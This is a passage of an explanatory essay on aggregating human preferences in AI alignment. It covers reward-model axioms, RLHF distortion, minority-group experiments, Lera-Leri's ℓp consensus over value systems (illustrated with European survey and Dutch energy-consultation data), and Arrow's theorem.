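Even that guarantee can fail under more realistic assumptions. A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it must generalise from their features. Ge and colleagues assume that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and that each person's complete ranking also comes from some weighted sum of them. They prove that the Bradley-Terry method then fails both requirements, as does any method in a broad family that fits rewards by minimising a convex penalty for disagreeing with raters.

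The proof uses a case like this. Answers vary in detail and warmth. A majority likes both, especially warmth, while a minority dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth. In the data, more detailed answers also tend to be warmer, so the model can fit most of the choices by putting a positive weight on detail and almost none on warmth. If two answers are nearly identical but one is very slightly less detailed and slightly warmer, everyone prefers that one, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed. The model ranks it lower because it has less detail and its extra warmth counts for almost nothing.

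Counting only the majority's choice on each pair, instead of every vote, restores majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind can guarantee Pareto optimality when rewards are linear. They propose a rule that satisfies both conditions. The rule is limited to rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the answers that can come first in such a ranking, first place goes to the one that beats the most other answers by majority vote, and each later place is filled the same way.

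This rule requires the majority's view on each pair and which preferences are unanimous, but no information about individual raters. Ge and colleagues presented it as theory and did not try to outperform existing methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) has since described an algorithm that violates the two requirements less often than linear Bradley-Terry on both synthetic and real data.

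Meeting these requirements wouldn't help Douwe. The rule from Ge and colleagues would choose wind, since 60% prefer it to each alternative. The axioms ensure that a reward model follows unanimous and majority preferences, but they aren't meant to protect the people who are outvoted.

### How far average welfare can fall

Gölz and colleagues study how far a training method can fall short for its users on average. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case the method achieves only half the possible average utility.

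They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that comparisons are unlimited, and that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with that person's own utilities. The parameter β measures how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

No method can avoid distortion if each person makes just one comparison. Suppose that 20% of users value answer X at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the remaining 80% value X at 0 and the others at 0.1. At β = 5, X wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. X has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but nothing in the data distinguishes X from the rest. In general, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is

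$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This is about 2.5 when β = 5. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF without a penalty for leaving the original model has a distortion of at most the square of this number, or 6.4. They also show that when β is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the best possible.

Keeping the assistant close to the original model, as developers do in practice, can make RLHF much worse. Suppose that 97% of users value answer Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 3% value only Y, at 1. People choose X over Y 71% of the time. But if Z is about 150 times as common in the comparisons as X or Y, nearly all the evidence about X and Y comes from comparisons with Z. X beats Z 3.2% of the time, while Y beats it 3.6% of the time because of the 3% who value only Y. So Y scores higher than X.

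That would be harmless if the assistant could write Z, which scores highest. But if the original model almost never writes Z, and the assistant must stay close to that model, training moves the assistant towards Y. Average utility is then 0.03, whereas X would have given 0.19. In cases like this the distortion grows exponentially with β, and it has no limit if the two answers the developer samples for each pair are correlated.

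This example only works if the answers people compared were very different from those the assistant tends to write. That could happen when a developer reuses comparisons of another model's answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two sets of answers match. They also point out that public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank language models with the same formula, and so have the same weakness.

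Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, avoids the exponential losses. It searches for a policy that does at least as well in comparisons as any other policy the developer permits. Its distortion never exceeds the best possible guarantee, however the developer samples pairs. It therefore looks clearly better than RLHF, as long as the goal is average utility and the worst case is a good guide to ordinary cases. It changes little for Douwe, because wind beats both alternatives 60–40 and the resulting policy also recommends wind.

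### Experiments with majorities and minorities

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that an assistant trained on one reward must serve a group with distinctive preferences less well than an assistant trained for that group alone could. The shortfall is at least proportional to how different the group's preferences are, multiplied by the share of people outside the group. They call this an impossibility result, but the theorem assumes linear rewards and guarantees only that the shortfall is above zero, so finding its size in practice requires experiments.

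The experiment used the language model GPT-4 to play two groups of raters with different tastes, and varied the groups' relative size. In the table below, accuracy is how often the reward model correctly predicted a group's choices. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by that group's tastes, preferred the trained assistant to the original.

| Training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
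|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward, groups 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

At 10:1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss, and the minority prefers the untrained assistant. The last row shows the method Chakraborty and colleagues propose, which trains for whichever group is worse off. They appear to have trained it on groups of equal size, so it should be compared with the first row. The minority gains eight points in that comparison, but the test used only 50 prompts, so a gap of that size could be due to chance.

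Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on human ratings from HelpSteer2 and measured the gap between each model's scores for the two answers in a pair. For a model trained on combined ratings, the gap averaged 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 points when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. An assistant trained on these scores would get nearly as clear a signal on divisive questions as on uncontroversial ones.

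Automatic evaluation has the same flaw. On MultiPref, a language model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that raters disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. An assistant built to handle disagreement differently might therefore score lower on such tests.

*PrefMoE* (2026) tested how methods perform on simulated control tasks as raters become more varied. It increased the pool of raters from 10 to 100 while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. Three methods that learn a single reward got worse. One of them filters out noisy labels, but this didn't help much because the new raters were consistent and simply had different preferences. A model with several specialised parts and a component that chooses between them kept nearly the same performance.

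Some new methods still assume one rater. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a method that learns from fewer comparisons by choosing the most informative ones to ask about. It worked well on artificial labels that all follow one reward. On labels from a crowd of people, neither this method nor its competitors did well, and choosing comparisons carefully was no better than picking them at random. The paper suggests that the crowd's preferences probably differed too much for a single reward to capture, and leaves methods for several raters to future work.

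### Repairs, and what they cost

Giving each answer a distribution of scores is the least demanding fix, since it doesn't require knowing who the raters are. The reward model learns a wider distribution for answers that divide people than for answers that don't. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the HH dataset, without giving the model any information about whether raters had judged a pair for helpfulness or for harmlessness.

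An ordinary reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One version of the new model did so on 13% when it scored answers by the bottom of their distributions instead of the average. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

The method has worked less well when people disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested another version on MultiPref, and it picked the answer that raters preferred 53% of the time, compared with 66% for an ordinary reward model. They matched the ordinary model by training on several people's ratings of each pair of answers, including how strong each preference was. Given one pair that had strongly divided raters and one that hadn't, their model correctly identified the divisive pair 62% of the time. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance, but 62% is still too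 low to rely on.

Detecting disagreement doesn't disadvantage the majority until someone acts on it. An assistant that avoids answers with a wide distribution would avoid recommending wind, because Douwe's side hates it. Any group with strong feelings would get something close to a veto, whether or not its reasons were good. The distribution also doesn't show who objects, so the developer can't check whether the same people lose every time.

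Learning one reward per group requires more information than anonymous choices between two answers, because different mixtures of people can produce the same totals. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues suggesting that developers should ask for richer feedback, such as choices among three answers. Developers who know which comparisons came from the same person can also group people by their choices. Chakraborty and colleagues start with two reward models, assign each rater to the one that better explains that rater's choices, retrain both, and repeat. After four rounds, they had sorted all their simulated raters correctly, though real people are unlikely to fall so neatly into two groups.

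Shirali and colleagues work out how much a developer needs to know to train one assistant on the average of the groups' rewards using a method like DPO, which skips the reward model. With two comparisons from each rater, the developer can make an approximate correction, because the comparisons show how much of the variation is between people. Feedback from every group on every pair makes an exact answer possible, but only if the developer discards all the pairs on which the groups disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no exact method of this type can use those pairs. A developer who wants to use all the data has to train a separate reward model for each group, which takes more computing power and storage.

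In the energy example, averaging the groups' rewards would favor rooftop panels. Each person on Femke's side would give up 1 so that each person on Douwe's side could avoid losing 5. Averaging assumes that the two scales are comparable, but the Bradley-Terry formula estimates the strength of a group's preferences from how consistent its choices are, so a decisive group gets more influence over the average than a hesitant one that cares just as much.

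Developers have little data on small groups, so raters' mistakes matter more. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains separate reward models for minorities, but gives less weight to a minority's choice the more strongly a model of the whole population rejects it. The justification is that such choices are more likely to be errors. However, they are also where the minority differs most from everyone else.

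Training for the worst-off group, as in MaxMin-RLHF, has the same requirements as learning a reward for each group, and the groups must also be fairly large. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports tests in which a minority had to make up about 20% of the raters before this training brought it close to parity with the majority. When the minority was smaller, the developer's estimate of its reward was too poor to protect it. *SharedRep-RLHF* addresses this by using everyone's data to learn the traits that groups have in common, which helps only if such traits exist.

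How much the majority loses depends on how far the groups' wishes conflict. In the experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, the majority lost at most about one percentage point compared with its best result under a single reward. In one experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. A wind farm and rooftop panels are harder to combine. If 99% of residents each gained 1 from the wind farm and 1% each lost 0.1, training for the worst-off group would still rule out the wind farm.

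Shirali and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which is that comparisons don't determine who is worst off. If B is worth 0 to everyone, and A is worth 1 to Femke's side and −5 to Douwe's, the worst-off group does better under B. Adding 10 to both scores for Douwe's side doesn't change any prediction about what people will choose, but it makes A worth 5 to that side and B worth 10. Femke's side is now worst off under either option, and it does better under A. The change raises the average for both options equally, so B stays 1.4 ahead. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore has to decide what counts as being equally well off, which no number of comparisons can settle.

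## Computing one consensus value system from many

A reward model combines people's preferences as a side effect of training, so its developer may never consciously decide how to combine them. Lera-Leri and colleagues make that decision explicit. Their method, published in 2022 and extended in 2024, computes the single value system with the smallest total distance to all the value systems in a group. Someone must first choose how to measure distance, and this choice can change which value ranks highest.

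### The distance formula

Each party contributes its value interpretations, its value priorities and a weight that determines how much it counts. The interpretations form a table with a row for each value and a column for each option. The priorities are either positions in a ranking or a table of pairwise grades.

Let $T_i[j]$ be party *i*'s number in cell *j* of one of these tables, $w_i$ the party's weight, and $T_S[j]$ the consensus number for the same cell. The total distance between the parties and the consensus is

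$$U_p = \left[\sum_i w_i \sum_j \big|T_i[j]-T_S[j]\big|^p\right]^{1/p}$$

The method picks the consensus numbers that make $U_p$ as small as possible. The parameter *p*, which is at least 1, controls how much more a large gap counts than a small one. At *p* = 1, a gap of 0.4 counts as much as four gaps of 0.1. At *p* = 2 it counts as much as 16 of them, and at *p* = 3 as much as 64. As *p* grows without limit, written *p* = ∞, only the largest gap matters:

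$$U_\infty = \max_{i,j}\big|T_i[j]-T_S[j]\big|$$

This family of distances comes from social choice theory. According to Lera-Leri and colleagues, González-Pachón and Romero had already used it to combine judgements, but could only deal with *p* = 1 and *p* = ∞. Lera-Leri and colleagues cover the cases in between by showing that the problem is a form of ℓ*p*-regression:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert Ax-b\rVert_p, \qquad A=\begin{bmatrix} w_1^{1/p} I\\ \vdots\\ w_N^{1/p} I\end{bmatrix},\quad b=\begin{bmatrix} w_1^{1/p}\, T_1\\ \vdots\\ w_N^{1/p}\, T_N\end{bmatrix}$$

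Ordinary regression finds the line with the smallest errors. Here the unknown *x* is the consensus table written as a list. Each party supplies one observation per cell, and the errors are the gaps between these observations and the consensus. The identity matrix *I* matches each observation to its cell. If five equally weighted parties each state one priority, *A* is a column of five ones and *b* lists their priorities.

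Standard techniques can then find the answer. At *p* = 2, the answer is the weighted mean of the parties' numbers. Linear programming solves *p* = 1 and *p* = ∞. For every other *p*, Lera-Leri and colleagues use an algorithm that takes a weighted average, adjusts the weights and repeats until the result stops changing. The recasting makes the calculation fast and reliable but gives no reason to prefer one *p* to another.

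### Why separate averages can mislead

Lera-Leri and colleagues run the calculation twice, once for interpretations and once for priorities. This can lose information about which interpretation goes with which priority.

In the version of the energy example where turbines have become expensive, Femke puts cost first and thinks turbines spoil the horizon, while Douwe puts landscape first and thinks a single site spares the countryside. The wind farm scores −0.30 for Femke and 0.25 for Douwe, an average of −0.025. Rooftop panels score 0.00 and −0.35, an average of −0.175, so the wind farm is better on average.

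With two equally weighted parties, every finite *p* above 1 gives the plain average in each cell. Cost and landscape each get a consensus weight of 0.5. The consensus judgements on landscape are −0.1 for wind and 0.1 for panels, and both options score −0.2 on cost. Overall, wind scores −0.15 and panels score −0.05, so panels rank higher under the consensus value system.

The result changes because Femke's view of the landscape now counts as much as Douwe's, although she gives landscape only a third as much weight as he does. A developer could avoid this by scoring the options for each person and then averaging the scores. That would produce a recommendation for those options, but not a value system that a municipality could inspect.

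### One priority, four values of *p*

Suppose that five parties with equal weights give a value priorities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The consensus depends on *p*:

| *p* | Consensus | Sum of the five gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 (the median) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 (the mean) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 1.22 | 0.43 |
| ∞ | 0.55 (midway between the extremes) | 1.45 | 0.35 |

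At *p* = 1, moving the consensus from 0.30 to 0.31 would put it 0.01 closer to two parties and 0.01 further from three, which increases the total distance. This doesn't depend on how far away the party at 0.9 is. If that party's priority were 0.5, the median would still be 0.3, while the mean would fall to 0.32 and the midpoint to 0.35.

At *p* = ∞, the consensus depends only on the lowest and highest numbers, so the priorities of 0.3 and 0.4 have no effect on it. This rewards exaggeration. By claiming a priority of 0, the party at 0.4 can lower the consensus from 0.55 to 0.45, much closer to what it wants. At *p* = 1 it gains nothing by lying, because a higher claim leaves the median at 0.3 and a claim of 0 moves it to 0.2, further from 0.4.

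### Do "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" fit?

Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* an "ethical principle". They call *p* = 1 utilitarian because it minimises the sum of everyone's distances from the consensus, which they equate with maximising total welfare. They call *p* = ∞ egalitarian because it minimises the furthest party's distance, which they liken to Rawls's concern for the worst-off. Both names follow earlier work in social choice theory.

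The names fit if each party loses welfare in exact proportion to the gap between its own numbers and the consensus. That might be roughly true of people who mainly want an official document to reflect their values. But most people in an energy consultation also care about what the municipality builds, which distance from the consensus doesn't measure.

*Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) uses the more common definitions of utilitarian and egalitarian rules. A utilitarian rule picks the option with the highest average utility, and an egalitarian rule picks the option that gives the least satisfied person the most utility.

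We can test the names with these definitions. Suppose the five priorities above are the weights five residents give to landscape, each resident puts the rest of their weight on cost, and the residents agree on all the interpretations. In the first case, panels score 1.0 on landscape and 0 on cost, while wind scores 0 on landscape and 0.5 on cost. In the second, panels score 0.6 on landscape, wind scores 0.9 on cost, and the other two scores are still 0.

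| | First case: panels | First case: wind | Second case: panels | Second case: wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare of the five residents | **2.00** | 1.50 | 1.20 | **2.70** |
| Welfare of the least satisfied resident | **0.20** | 0.05 | **0.12** | 0.09 |
| Score under the *p* = 1 consensus | 0.30 | **0.35** | 0.18 | **0.63** |
| Score under the *p* = 2 consensus | **0.40** | 0.30 | 0.24 | **0.54** |
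| Score under the *p* = ∞ consensus | **0.55** | 0.23 | 0.33 | **0.41** |

In the first case, the supposedly utilitarian consensus leads to choosing wind, although panels produce more total welfare. In the second, the supposedly egalitarian consensus also leads to wind, although panels are better for whoever is least satisfied. The names "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" are accurate in some cases, but a decision-maker can't rely on them.

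In both cases the *p* = 2 consensus picks the option with the highest total. In the office example, averaging Femke's and Douwe's rewards gave the reward of a person with the average θ. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves the same for any utilities that are weighted sums of an outcome's features. Maximising total welfare therefore requires the mean of the weights, which is the *p* = 2 consensus. The proof assumes that everyone describes the outcomes in the same way, so it doesn't cover Femke and Douwe when they interpret landscape differently.

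A median also treats strong minority views very differently from a utilitarian sum. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) lists the sum's bias towards the strong opinions of small groups as a drawback. At *p* = 1, by contrast, the party at 0.9 would have the same effect on the result if it were at 0.5. This makes *p* = 1 closer to majority rule than to utilitarianism, and Lera-Leri and colleagues say that it gives the best result "from the point of view of the majority".

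The word "egalitarian" is also a poor fit when a table has many cells. The formula for *p* = ∞ uses only the largest gap in any one cell, so a party that disagrees moderately about everything can count for less than a party that disagrees sharply about one thing. The party furthest from the consensus also may not be badly off. A wealthy resident with unusual priorities who is content with either energy policy could determine the result.

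### Thirty-four European countries

Lera-Leri and colleagues first tried the method on the European Values Study, a large survey of people's attitudes. They treated each of 34 countries as one party. The example used two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two options, divorce and parenting by same-sex couples. They present this as a simplified illustration rather than a finding about Europe.

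A country's priority for religiosity is the share of its respondents who call religion important in their lives, and its priority for permissiveness is the remaining share. Its interpretation of religiosity is what the first group thinks of the two options, on a scale from −1 to 1, and its interpretation of permissiveness is what the second group thinks of them. Denmark, for example, gets 0.53 for divorce under religiosity because religious Danes tend to accept divorce. This is a loose use of "interpretation", since a religious person can accept divorce without believing that it promotes religiosity.

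The consensus priority of religiosity over permissiveness came out as follows, where anything above 0.5 means that religiosity wins:

| *p* | All countries count equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With population weights, the preferred value changes from permissiveness to religiosity between *p* = 2 and *p* = 3. Some interpretations also change sign. For example, the consensus judgement of same-sex parenting under permissiveness goes from 0.187 at *p* = 1 to −0.077 at *p* = ∞.

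At *p* = 1, the population-weighted answer is a weighted median, so it must be one country's own figure, and only Austria's figure rounds to 0.44. Large countries where most people don't consider religion important, such as Germany, France and Britain, keep the median below 0.5.

At *p* = ∞, the answer is the midpoint between the two most extreme countries. The full table of countries in Lera-Leri and colleagues gives Czechia the lowest priority for religiosity, 0.22, and Georgia the highest, 0.94:

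$$\frac{0.22+0.94}{2}=0.58$$

The other 32 countries could have any priorities between those two without changing the result. Without Georgia, the highest figure would be Montenegro's 0.87, and the consensus would fall to 0.545.

Population matters less as *p* grows because the regression multiplies each party's numbers by $w_i^{1/p}$, which approaches 1. If one country has 20 times the population of another, then at *p* = 1 the weighting has the same effect as making the larger country's gaps 20 times as wide. The factor falls to 2.7 at *p* = 3 and 1.35 at *p* = 10. At *p* = ∞ it is 1, so the choice of population weights has no effect on the result.

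### Results that the data don't determine

Some of the published figures are only one of several equally good answers. When all 34 countries count equally at *p* = 1, Lera-Leri and colleagues report a consensus of 0.504 and conclude that religiosity narrowly wins over permissiveness. But with an even number of countries, any value between the middle two has the same total distance from the countries' values. The middle two are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51, so a consensus of 0.49 would have been equally good, and permissiveness would have won.

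At *p* = ∞, the problem affects most of the interpretations. The 2022 and 2024 papers appear to use the same data but report different consensus judgements of divorce under permissiveness, 0.234 and 0.159. Both are optimal because only the largest gap between a country and the consensus counts. The widest disagreement in the data is about same-sex parenting under permissiveness, where Azerbaijan has −0.85 and Iceland 0.70, so even the best consensus leaves a gap of 0.775. The other cells can take any value that keeps every country within 0.775.

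For divorce under religiosity, the countries range from −0.50 (Georgia) to 0.56 (Sweden). Any consensus between about −0.21 and 0.27 is therefore optimal, so the method doesn't determine whether the consensus is for or against divorce. The 2024 figures are close to the midpoint of the range in every cell, which is a sensible choice, but the distance formula doesn't require it.

### A country is already an average

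Treating each country as one party combines its citizens before the calculation starts. Georgia's 0.94 includes the 6% of respondents who don't consider religion important, and Czechia's 0.22 includes the 22% who do. The method doesn't count either group as a separate party, so it doesn't measure how far the consensus is from their views. Setting *p* = ∞ is meant to be fair to a minority, but it pulls the result towards Georgia, where religious people are a large majority.

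The grouping also affects the numbers. Suppose instead that every citizen is a party, with a priority of 1 for anyone who considers religion important and 0 for anyone else. The population-weighted mean of 0.495 implies that slightly more than half of the citizens have a priority of 0. The results would then be:

| *p* | Countries as parties, weighted by population | Citizens as parties |
|---|---|---|
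| 1 | 0.444 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.5 |

Only the mean is the same either way. At *p* = 1, a slight preference for permissiveness becomes an absolute one, and at *p* = ∞, a preference for religiosity becomes a tie. (Giving each citizen a 0 or a 1 is crude, but the survey question doesn't measure how anyone would trade off the two values.) Someone has to decide who the parties are before choosing *p*.

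### From points and reasons to Dutch value systems

The 2024 paper added the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation, in which the parties are individual residents. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues report that 1,376 people took part in April and May 2020, and that 876 of them gave written reasons for at least one choice, for a total of 3,229 reasons. Lera-Leri and colleagues aggregated 795 value systems with equal weights. At least 581 participants (42%) therefore had no influence on the consensus.

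Four annotators read the reasons, marked the values they found and agreed on a list of 18. The researchers kept the five with at least 250 mentions each. Siebert and colleagues then estimated each participant's value system with the method from *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (2022). The method rests on a philosophical claim that people who value something will treat it as a reason when they deliberate, so a value that influenced a choice should appear in the person's explanation of it.

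The method starts with the same yes-or-no table for everyone. The table marks a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 reasons across all participants connect the two. It then corrects the table for each person in two steps and ranks the values by the points given to the options they are relevant to.

Suppose a participant gives 60 points to large-scale generation in a few places, mentioning only landscape, and 40 points to becoming a major energy supplier, mentioning only cooperation. If the starting table marks cost-effectiveness, landscape and cooperation as relevant to both options, all three values score 100.

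- The first correction compares the participant's reasons with each other. Landscape explains one choice and cooperation the other, so the method removes landscape from the second option and cooperation from the first. Landscape now scores 60 and cooperation 40.
- The second compares the reasons with the choices. Cost-effectiveness still scores 100, but the participant never mentioned it, so the method removes it from both options and its score falls to 0.

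Cost-effectiveness has gone from joint first to joint last because the participant didn't write about it.

Liscio, Siebert and colleagues report that resolving such conflicts brought the estimates closer to those of human evaluators. This is reasonable evidence that the method interprets the text well, but not that people write down everything that matters to them. A participant may leave out cost because it seems too obvious to mention.

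### The Dutch consensus

Lera-Leri and colleagues computed the consensus position of each value, where 1 would mean that everyone ranked it first:

| *p* | Cost-effectiveness | Landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

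Cost-effectiveness and landscape tie for first place at *p* = 1. From *p* = 2 to *p* = 10, cost-effectiveness is ahead of landscape, and the other three values are nearly level. At *p* = ∞, all five tie at 3, the middle of the 1-to-5 scale. Such a tie is likely in any large consultation because it takes only one person at each end of the scale for each value, so it reveals very little about the residents of Súdwest-Fryslân.

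Aggregation loses even more of the interpretations. Each participant's table contains only zeros and ones, so the mean at *p* = 2 is the share of participants for whom a value is relevant to an option. Only three shares reach 18%: 45.2% for leadership when the municipality takes charge, 39.6% for self-determination when residents generate their own energy, and 34.9% for landscape when large-scale generation is confined to a few places.

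Since no share exceeds one half, every median is 0, so the *p* = 1 consensus is that no value is relevant to any option. At *p* = ∞, every entry is 0.5, because at least one participant has a 1 and at least one has a 0 for every combination of value and option. All six policies get the same score under either consensus, whatever the priorities, so neither can help the municipality choose between them.

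A zero usually seems to mean that a participant didn't mention the value in connection with that option, since the large entries are all close to the counts of mentions. For example, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues count 349 mentions of leadership in the reasons for letting the municipality take charge, and 45.2% of 795 participants is 359. Participants could give reasons only for options to which they had given points.

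The *p* = 2 table is more informative, but participants' silence about some options distorts it too. If the five values count equally, the municipality-led option comes first with an average of 0.79 relevant values per participant, followed by residents generating their own energy (0.78) and large-scale generation in a few places (0.52). These three options also received the most points, in the same order. The table may partly reflect each option's popularity, since participants gave few reasons for options that few of them chose.

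### What moving from *p* = 1 to *p* = ∞ costs

To help decision-makers choose *p*, Lera-Leri and colleagues measure how far each consensus lies from the two extremes. In the Dutch data, the consensus is equally far from both at a *p* of about 3. It is practically the same as at *p* = ∞ once *p* exceeds 13 for the rankings and 15 for the interpretations. In the European data, the equidistant point lies between 2 and 3, and the consensus is practically the same as at *p* = ∞ once *p* exceeds 6 for priorities and 7 for interpretations. Choosing *p* = 8 instead of *p* = ∞ therefore has some effect on the Dutch consensus but almost none on the European one.

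They also report the residuals, the gaps between individual participants and the consensus. For the Dutch rankings, the largest residual falls from 3.0 positions at *p* = 1 to 2.0 at *p* = ∞, while the mean residual rises by up to 8%. However, the consensus at *p* = ∞ is a five-way tie, so the municipality can't use it to tell which priorities matter most to residents.

For the interpretations, the largest residual falls from 1.0 to 0.5, but the mean residual rises to 0.5. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe this rise as sevenfold. Their *p* = 2 table implies a starting mean of about 0.09, which would make the increase about 5.4 times, but the mean gets much worse on either figure.

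*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* compared the same two extremes on data from 876 participants. Its satisfaction score is 0 for a perfect match and falls with the square of each gap. For the interpretations, *p* = ∞ kept everyone's score between −12.33 and −8, while *p* = 1 produced the widest range of any method tested, including some very low scores. Squaring penalises large gaps, which favours *p* = ∞. The paper's own method, which allows several agreements, gave most participants higher scores than *p* = ∞ did.

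The comparison changes if we use plain distances, adding up the gaps over the whole table. The average participant has just under three ones in a table of 30 cells, and a participant with three ones is 3 away from the *p* = 1 consensus. Every participant is exactly 15 away from the *p* = ∞ consensus, so it treats them all equally, but anyone with fewer than 15 ones is closer to a table of zeros.

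## Where a single consensus fails, and the case for several

No choice of *p* produces a useful consensus when people share a value but hold opposite views about what promotes it. The two people in the example from Abia and colleagues both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. Suppose each gives security a weight of 0.8 and cost a weight of 0.2. On security, the first person rates gun ownership at 1 and gun control at −1, and the second does the reverse. Both think gun control is expensive to enforce and rate it at −0.5 on cost.

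Averaging gives both policies a judgement of 0 on security. In the consensus value system, security ranks first but neither policy affects it, which neither person believes. The choice then depends on cost, where gun ownership scores 0 and gun control scores −0.1. The result is defensible as a decision, because two equal and opposite views cancel out, but it misdescribes what both people value.

Abia and colleagues suggest several ways out:

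- Leave out any value that people interpret too differently. Here the consensus would cover only cost.
- Split security into "private security" and "public security". The two people can then agree on what each policy does, and they differ only in their priorities. The scores stay the same, but anyone reading the consensus can see the disagreement.
- Impose one interpretation on everybody, which they recommend when views are opposed. But whoever defines security would then largely have decided the policy on guns.
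- Compute several consensuses.

### When the consensus rejects what everyone accepts

Averaging can also go wrong when people agree about what to do. Suppose Súdwest-Fryslân is considering a battery park to store electricity. Femke cares only about cost. She expects the park to save a little money (+0.2) and ruin the landscape (−1). Douwe cares only about landscape. He expects the park to improve it slightly (+0.2), because some overhead cables would be removed, and to be ruinously expensive (−1). Doing nothing scores 0.

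| | Weight on cost | Weight on landscape | Judgement on cost | Judgement on landscape | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Femke | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Douwe | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Averaged system | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Both residents want the park, but the value system meant to represent them rejects it. This can happen with less extreme weights too. If each resident gave their main value a weight of 0.9 and the other a weight of 0.1, and rated the park 0.4 on their main value and −1 on the other, both would score it at 0.26. The averaged system would score it at −0.3.

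The error has an exact size. For each value, the average of weight times judgement equals the average weight times the average judgement, plus the covariance between the two. Averaging the tables separately drops the covariance:

$$\text{average score} - \text{score of the averages} = \sum_v \operatorname{Cov}(w_v, J_v)$$

In the first example, the covariance is 0.3 for each value, and together these account for the whole difference between 0.2 and −0.4. The error disappears if everyone interprets the values in the same way. It also disappears if the people who care most about a value judge the options by it much as others do, but this seems unlikely for energy policy. The residents who care most about landscape may well be those who think turbines damage it most. Separate averaging would then make turbines look better than the residents, on average, think they are.

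The problem disappears if the average counts each person's judgement on a value in proportion to the weight that person gives the value. The consensus score then always equals the average of the individual scores. In this example, Femke alone would determine the judgement on cost and Douwe alone would determine the judgement on landscape, so the park would score 0.2.

Whether that is an improvement depends on what the judgements are about. If Douwe has good reason to expect ruinous costs, Femke would want to know, and might then oppose the park. Each approves only because of a forecast that the other rejects. Economists call such agreement spurious unanimity, and it is a reason to pool the forecasts before asking anyone what they want. But if the judgements express taste, such as finding a battery park ugly, there is no mistake to correct, and the consensus has overruled everybody.

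Ge and colleagues proved that reward models can also overrule unanimous preferences, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) proves that this can happen with only two voters.

Abia and colleagues propose comparing decisions instead of tables. Their principle, minimal decision divergence, is to choose the value system whose ranking of the options differs least from the rankings given by people's own value systems. One can measure the difference by counting the pairs of options that two rankings order differently, or by comparing numerical scores. In the battery example, a consensus that approves the park matches both residents' rankings, so the method would lead to approval.

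The principle is not yet a working method. The calculation grows with the number of options, so Abia and colleagues recommend it for small sets and suggest sampling from larger ones. Many value systems also lead to the same decisions, a difficulty they don't discuss. Femke's and Douwe's systems both approve the park at 0.2, so either could serve as the "consensus". The choice matters as soon as circumstances change. If the park came to cost slightly more than it saved, Femke's system would reject it, while Douwe's would still approve it.

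### Arrow's theorem

Someone might hope to find an aggregation rule with none of these defects. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is impossible for rules that combine rankings. Suppose that at least two people each rank at least three options, and that we want a rule with these properties:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings, and always gives a complete and consistent group ranking. If the group ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C.
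- If everybody ranks A above B, so does the group (the Pareto condition).
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's (no dictator).

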